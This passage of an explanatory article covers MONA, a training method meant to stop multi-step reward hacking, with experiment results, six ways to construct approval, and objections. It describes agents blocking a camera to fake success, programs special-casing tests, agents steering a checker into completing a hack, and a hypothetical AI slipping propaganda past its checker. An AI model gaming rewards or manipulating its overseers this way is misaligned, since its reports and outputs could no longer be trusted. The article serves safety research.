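The researchers then varied how many steps of later reward counted, from one (MONA) to all 50 (ordinary training). With one step and accurate approval, the agent pushed in a single box. As more steps counted, the agent began to block the camera, first from starting positions where the trick took fewer steps.

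Random errors in the approval did less damage than Lindner had expected. An agent with a poor checker needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but Lindner told Filan that horizons of roughly 5 to 15 steps still gave the intended behaviour. Consistent errors would be more dangerous, as with the labels of a reward machine. Lindner considers it an open question whether real checkers consistently overrate the first steps of hacks.

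Neural networks gave similar results. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) took the first two rows of this table from the original researchers' released data and added an agent trained with a learned approver.

| Training | Blocked the camera and hacked | Pushed in one box as intended | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% | About 1 million |
| MONA, perfect approver | 0% | 99.9% | About 1 million |
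| MONA, learned approver | 0% | 11.9% | 1,536 |

In Farquhar and colleagues' tests, one of three agents given ordinary training never learned the trick and earned much less reward. They also used MONA to train an agent that started out always blocking the camera. MONA removed this habit in about as many steps as it took to teach the task from scratch, so it can remove a hack an agent already uses as well as keep agents from discovering one.

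Heath's learned approver consisted of two simple statistical models trained on sample runs. One estimated the chance of the intended behaviour and the other the chance of a hack, and the approval was the difference between the two. The best agent trained this way, shown in the table, never hacked but failed to do the task about 88 per cent of the time.

This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Training lasted the equivalent of about 30 full-length runs, and an agent that can rarely push in one box is unlikely to manage a hack that needs two. More training might make the agent competent or bring back the hacking. Most of Heath's results also come from a single training run per setting. The approver learned from examples of hacking, which would not be available for a hack that nobody has recognised.

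### Six ways to decide on approval

An agent can still be rewarded for later outcomes if the approval depends on them. Farquhar and colleagues showed this in the loan task by having a frozen model finish the task after the agent's first step and using the final score as the approval. Hacking returned because the agent learned first steps that led the frozen model to complete the hack.

The building manager could make the same mistake by simulating the rest of each delivery. If the simulated courier throws parcels whenever the camera faces the wall, turning the camera scores 0.439 and walking on scores 0.426, so the manager would approve the turn without seeing why it helps. If the simulated courier always carries its parcel, turning the camera scores only 0.417. The approval in the box-pushing task was also based on a policy's later rewards, but it was safe because that policy would never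 push in a second box.

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe.

| Source of the approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The checker predicts whether the step would help if the checker finished the task personally | Rules out any plan the checker could not carry out |
| The checker predicts how useful the step is if the agent continues, without seeing what it does next | The checker may misjudge the step |
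| A stronger predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market, makes the forecast | The predictor may foresee a hack and count it as success |
| The checker finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the resulting reward | The agent may steer the checker into completing a hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Allows any hack that works in the simulator |
| The agent finishes the task in reality, and the checker calculates the usual return | Identical to ordinary training |

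They expect the second method to be the right choice in many cases, because people can often judge a plan they could not have invented or carried out. They used this kind of approval in the main experiments with language models.

Filan pointed out the danger of a manager who correctly predicts an early delivery but not how the courier will achieve it. A manager who sees no use in turning the camera will not approve it, and one who foresees the throw will object. A prediction market on delivery times could produce this partial knowledge, because some traders may know about the throw while the manager sees only the price. Lindner agreed that prediction markets could fail in this way, but expects such partial knowledge to be uncommon when people make the forecasts themselves.

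The checker can take some results into account. In the discussion of Farquhar and colleagues' blog post about MONA, Rohin Shah, who also worked on MONA, recommended showing the checker of a computer-using agent the screen immediately after each action. The checker could then catch simple mistakes, such as clicking the wrong link, without seeing how the rest of the task turns out.

### How large can a checkable step be?

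A step in MONA is the stretch of behaviour the checker judges at once, so choosing its size means deciding how large a subgoal people can check. If each room is one step, turning the camera in room two and throwing the parcel in room ten belong to different steps, so the reward for throwing cannot encourage the turn. If the whole delivery is one step, the same trick is a single-step hack, which MONA does not prevent. If every movement is a step, the manager must make 100 judgements per delivery instead of ten.

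Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest step that people can evaluate accurately, as long as it is safely smaller than the agent would need to do unacceptable harm. Lindner told Filan that a step should also be too small for the agent to set up a plan that people could not recover from. For a research agent, people might judge its approach after an hour instead of its results after a day. For a computer-using agent, Shah suggested steps of perhaps 100 small actions, such as clicks. Chatbot training often uses fairly short steps already, since a person rates one response and the model learns to improve that response regardless of how the rest of the conversation goes.

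The longest safe horizon depends on how many steps a hack needs. In a version of the box-pushing task where the agent needed up to three boxes to block the camera, the horizon could be longer without the agent hacking. But a designer who does not know about a hack cannot know how many steps it takes, and so has to estimate cautiously. The safe horizon for a very capable agent is unknown and may be short.

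A designer can also keep the steps small and let each one count a few later rewards:

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᴹ⁻¹r_M₋₁ + approval at the end of this stretch

Setting M = 1 gives MONA, and setting M to cover the whole task gives ordinary training. Values in between often allow better plans but set a less clear limit, because rewards beyond the horizon still shape the agent's later actions, and those actions affect the rewards for its earlier ones.

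A longer horizon can lead to worse results. Suppose one route earns 1, then −10, then 100, and another earns −1, then 10, then −100. An agent that counts one step picks the first route, which earns 91 in total. An agent that counts two steps compares −9 with 9 and picks the second, which earns −91. An agent that counts all three picks the first again. An agent with a short horizon can therefore choose a good long plan by accident, or a long hack. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues could not prove that a given horizon rules out all hacks that take longer than that. They think an agent is unlikely to find a long hack by accident.

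### Hacks that fit in one step

MONA does not prevent hacks within a single step. In the programming task, some models wrote programs that recognised each test and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. The length penalty of 0.002 per character discouraged this. Ten special cases of 40 characters each would reduce the reward by 0.8, which is most of the reward for passing every test.

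Farquhar and colleagues accept this limitation but argue that single-step hacks are easier to deal with. Within one step, the agent has fewer ways to tamper with the evaluation and fewer chances to reach situations that people have never seen. A designer can also choose steps too small to do much harm. Farquhar and colleagues recommend combining MONA with better methods of judging single steps. Asking the agent to explain each step may help the checker, but it also gives the agent another way to win approval for a bad step.

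The argument is weaker when one action has large effects. A courier that throws a fragile parcel does all the damage in one step, and a computer agent can send a payment with one click. In such cases, a check before the action would be more useful than approval that only changes what the agent learns afterwards.

### The case against myopic training

In 2020, Richard Ngo argued that myopic training may offer little protection, because a checker has to predict long-run consequences to guide a capable agent. In an example that Filan recounts, an AI writes a book one paragraph at a time. The checker judges the first paragraph by imagining the rest of the book, which contains pro-AI propaganda. If the propaganda persuades the checker, or if the checker foresees only that the book will sell, the checker approves a paragraph that is part of a manipulative plan.

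The mathematics supports part of this objection. Any approval function A can be converted into an ordinary reward:

A(s, a) − γ max A(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the actions available in the next state. For an agent trained on this reward over the whole task, the best achievable long-run value of each action is exactly A, because the discounted value of the next state cancels the second term. Both agents therefore have the same best policy.

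Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the future reward that the best policy would earn, MONA finds a policy that is just as good. If the reward is flawed, that policy may be a hack, so the short horizon cannot provide safety by itself. The protection comes from a checker whose forecasts give no credit for strategies the checker does not understand or would not accept.

Lindner agreed that a manipulative plan could be the best policy under MONA, but thought training was unlikely to find it. Training reinforces steps that earn more approval now, and preparing a hack usually looks strange or wasteful, like turning a camera to the wall. The agent would have to keep taking such steps even though others earned more approval.

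Filan was not fully convinced, because some preparations look useful. Suppose an AI sets up a company to meet a profit target. A checker may correctly predict that the company will meet the target but not foresee that it will do so dishonestly. Lindner replied that a checker who approves the company because of that prediction has built the final reward into the approval. A good approval method has to avoid this, and Lindner said the researchers had no general way to do so.

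A myopically trained agent may also plan ahead on its own. Language models, for example, learn to predict one token at a time, yet they can write coherent paragraphs. Farquhar and colleagues, citing Ngo, accept that an agent could reason about its own goals and take a step now that commits it to pursuing them later. MONA would not reward this planning, but an agent that does well in training might happen to plan this way.

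### What the agent gives up

An agent trained with MONA will usually earn less measured reward than an ordinary agent, because it does not maximise the total. This is a real loss if the reward is accurate. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time and recommended more monitoring instead. They developed it for much more capable systems, whose hacks people may be unable to detect. Someone also has to provide the approval, and Lindner expects this to take more resources than the simpler training saves.

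The agent can still do better than its checker. Suppose the approval for each step equals the reward that the checker would earn by taking over afterwards. If the agent always picks the step with the highest total of immediate reward and approval, it will earn at least as much on average as the checker would, from every starting point. This standard result in reinforcement learning assumes that the checker's forecasts are accurate. Lindner made a similar point about research, where recognising a good proposal is easier than thinking of one.

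It is less clear how much a MONA agent would lose by giving up plans that surprise people. The researchers' example of such a plan is AlphaGo's 37th move. Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks this example overstates the loss. Commentators found the move unusual but began to see its point once they studied it. Some opening moves that Go programs discovered are harder to appreciate, and a person may need to look about ten moves ahead, in a game of around 200, to understand them.

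More realistic tests would help to settle this. Farquhar and colleagues tried some at the start of the project but had trouble getting any multi-step training to work with language models, and most of the team has since moved on. Filan suggested training a Go program with approval from a program that plays like a strong amateur, to see how far it could surpass that level. Lindner thought this was feasible. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so reward hacking would not distort a comparison with ordinary training, and any shortfall would be the performance lost by using MONA.
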